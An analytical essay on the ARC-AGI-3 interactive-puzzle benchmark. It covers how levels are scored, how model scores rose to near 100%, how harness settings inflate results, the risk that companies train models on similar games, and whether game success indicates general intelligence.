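The foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that somebody solved each one, not that a typical person could solve them all.

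The score for a finished level is

$$\left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{player's actions}}\right)^2$$

with a small bonus for players who beat the human figure. That figure is roughly the median among the people who finished the level. If five people finished, for example, it is the third-lowest number of actions. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between them.

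If the human figure is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 would score 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15. A model that finishes the first three levels with twice the human number of actions on each, and then gets stuck, scores 6/15 × 25%, or 10%, for the game.

An overall score therefore doesn't measure the share of games solved. A model could score 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the human figure, or by matching people on some levels and never finishing the others.

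### From 0.5% to 62.7%

At first the models could hardly play. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the best score at the release was 0.37%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.6 got 0.25%. The foundation then replaced its human baseline, the second-best of ten players, with the less demanding median. In its April figures, Opus 4.6 was first with 0.50% and Gemini had 0.40%. The order hardly matters when scores are this low, because a model would score 0.5% if it finished only the first of five levels, at human speed, in one game out of 13.

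Part of the difficulty may have been seeing the games rather than working out their rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt five of the public games with short strings of text instead of grids, and people no longer needed fewer steps than the models. The copies were rough because some of the puzzles are inherently spatial, and five games is a small sample. But GPT-5 also did much better on Raven's matrices when characters replaced the pictures, so the explanation is plausible.

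Scores rose quickly, from 0.43% for GPT-5.5 in the spring to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called the July result scandalously bad compared with people but scandalously good compared with other models. He noted that if the trend continued, models would reach the top of the benchmark by the end of the year, which turned out to be right. Two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 solved five games no model had solved before and used algebra to describe some puzzles, including equations for reflections.

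In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. On the same day it also scored 99.9%.

### What the harness adds

The two figures come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the games. OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part too.

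OpenAI ran the games again with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. News reports compared that score with Opus 5's 30.16%, but Opus 5 had earned its score on the harder private games.

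Chollet largely accepted the complaint. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings that are available to every customer. He admitted that letting each company use its own settings makes comparisons less equal, but thought this acceptable if the settings and costs are clear.

The foundation therefore tested Astra both ways. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter keeps the hidden reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers:

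| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort made almost no difference to the score with the adapter but a large difference without the adapter. However, in that second setting Astra did better with no hidden reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model without hidden reasoning has to reason in its visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps.

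TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still an eightfold rise in two months.

The Standard harness figure is better for ranking models from different companies, because the harness treats them all alike. The adapter figure seems fairer for comparing a model with people, since nobody wiped the testers' memories after each move. The adapter also contains no knowledge of the games, unlike the notes that Agno gave to Gemini. The foundation is stricter and thinks a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness.

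But the foundation's own earlier argument has not held up well. In early tests, the foundation tried specially built harnesses on all the public games. With one from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that the way models received the games did not limit them. Yet Astra's scores at low effort show that a general memory setting can raise a score by 80 points.

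Even the 62.7% may be higher than an ordinary person would score. OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, and the private ones are harder. Alberto writes that people reliably score above 90%, but he gives no source, and OpenAI's estimate fits better with the rule for including games, which required only two in ten people to have finished them. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, so an independent calculation would be useful.

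In the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected people to stay more efficient than models even after models learned to finish the games. Instead, models usually either failed to understand a game or understood it and played about as efficiently as people.

People are still much cheaper than Astra. Astra's run cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 a game, while the foundation paid its testers about $13 per attempt before bonuses. People therefore get far better results per dollar, the kind of measure Yudkowsky's definition suggests, though Astra gets better results for the same amount of experience within the game.

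### Whether a near-perfect score shows general ability

After Astra's launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that "AGI has arrived". Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don’t Tell the Whole Story* observes that Nvidia had good reason to want people to believe this, and cites the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who prefers the term "jagged AGI" for systems that are superhuman at some things and unreliable at others. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

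Preparation is a more serious problem than the label. The scoring limits how much experience a player gets during a game, but not how much it had beforehand. A company can generate thousands of similar games and have its model practise on them before the test. Keeping the official games private stops the model from memorising them, but the model can still become an expert at games of that type.

Something like this probably happened with the foundation's earlier benchmarks, which used static puzzles instead of games. When Gemini 3 worked on one of them, its reasoning used the puzzles' standard number code for colours, such as 3 for green, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. Its training data must have included such puzzles.

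The evidence is weaker for ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic finished Opus 5 after the format became public, and Guanghan Ning tested the model on Witness, his own private set of interactive puzzle games. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4, effectively tied with two other models, and that its gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game built from common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

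A player who knows the hidden rules before the first move can't have learned them from the game. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on this kind of puzzle, though Witness can't show what data Anthropic used. The foundation credits better reasoning. Both explanations could be true, and each of the two telling examples is only one game. Many of the human testers must have played video games for years, but they had not practised for this benchmark. By the autumn, a company had good reason to make sure its model had practised for it.

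The newest scores make the problem worse. In November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list doesn't specify the harness, but its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the adapter result, so the new scores should be compared with Astra's 99.9% rather than its 62.7%. The benchmark is no longer much help in determining which of the three leading companies has the most able model.

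It still separates other models that look alike on older tests:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |

The models did about equally well on the static puzzles in the first two columns, but not in the third column. Success at one kind of new puzzle was therefore a very poor guide to success at another. Different harnesses may explain part of the gap in the third column, and Anthropic may have trained its model on more games.

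A test in a different domain shows the same thing among the leaders. In late November the research firm Artificial Analysis had nine language models write code to control a simulated humanoid robot. Each model got five practice runs at each of ten tasks and could save instructions for later. It then faced rooms with a different layout and lighting. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, reports the scores. The table shows five models that also have an ARC-AGI-3 score on the foundation's list, leaving out GPT-6.2 Sol because it shares an entry with GPT-6.2 Astra:

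| Model | ARC-AGI-3 | Robot tasks (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 100.00% | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | 57.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.95% | 46.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | 45.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.37% | 33.1 |

The models' scores differ by at most 4 points on the games and by as much as 38 on the robot tasks. All nine models steered the robot perfectly through a warehouse, but none got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in total.

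Poor results with robots don't prove that the models have no general ability, because a robot's performance also depends on its body and controls. Robocurve, a research group, gave GPT-6 Astra better software for moving a pair of real robot arms. The same model then stood three bottles upright in all ten attempts, up from five out of ten, and the typical time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. The failures with laundry may be due as much to the robot's hand as to the model controlling it. But the hand may not fully explain them, since a person with clumsy hands could probably still get one sock into the machine.

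### Video games and human intelligence

People's performance across video games is strongly related to their general ability as measured by intelligence tests. In 2015 the psychologist María Ángeles Quiroga and her colleagues had 188 students play 12 video games and take 11 intelligence tests. The general factor in the game scores correlated at 0.93 with the general factor in the test scores. This may be partly because the games included brain-training games, which are a lot like intelligence tests. When Quiroga's team used games from other genres in 2019, the correlation was still 0.79.

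Those figures describe what many games have in common, not the result of any one game. Suppose a single game has a loading of 0.6 on the general factor for games. With the lower figure, its scores would correlate with general ability at 0.6 × 0.79, or about 0.47, and the better of two players would have the greater general ability about 66% of the time. Comparing their average scores across ten such games would raise this to about 76%. Being champion at one game is therefore much weaker evidence of general ability than doing well at ten.

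People who are good at unfamiliar games have usually not trained for them specially, so their results reflect an ability that also helps elsewhere. The same may not be true of a model, because a company can train it on such games alone.

The games researcher Julian Togelius and his colleagues have argued that AI models fail at unfamiliar games. The first ARC-AGI-3 scores supported this argument. Later scores do not, at least for short, turn-based puzzles, because the best models now finish private games in fewer moves than most people. A narrower version of the argument still holds, since Opus 5 had trouble when Witness combined rules in an unusual way, and most of the smaller models on the foundation's list still score below 6%.

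OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished *Pokémon FireRed* using only images of the screen. This is weak evidence about unfamiliar games, because the internet has many guides to Pokémon. The model also beat a random daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's training data ended. This is better evidence, but knowledge of the first *Slay the Spire* probably helped, and a single win could be largely luck.

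These examples also depend on someone's choice of games. *AI GameStore* (2026) proposes an open-ended evaluation of machine general intelligence that uses human games in general. People keep inventing games about building, bluffing, trading, fighting and solving murders, so a benchmark that kept adding them would be harder to exhaust than a fixed list of 135.

But human games are a biased sample of environments. Designers want people to enjoy them, so the rules are usually consistent, the goal is within reach, and the player soon finds out whether an idea has worked. The foundation also sent a game back to its designer if fewer than two people in ten could finish it, and aimed for games that a person could complete in about 20 minutes. The human score of 100% reflects this selection as much as it reflects human ability.

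Some selection of problems is unavoidable because, by the no-free-lunch theorem, no player is better than another when every possible problem counts equally. Choosing problems that people can solve makes sense for testing whether a machine can do what people do, but much less sense for testing whether a performer could win anywhere. A fund manager, for example, may need decades to find out whether her method works, which is longer than players of any popular game have to wait.

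Evaluators could test how much the selection of games matters by adding games that nobody designed for people. Legg and Hutter suggested using randomly generated programs as environments. Most would be dull and many impossible to learn, but some would reward a player who noticed a pattern. If one player beat another at both kinds of game, with the same number of moves and no practice beforehand, its lead could not simply come from knowing what human designers like.
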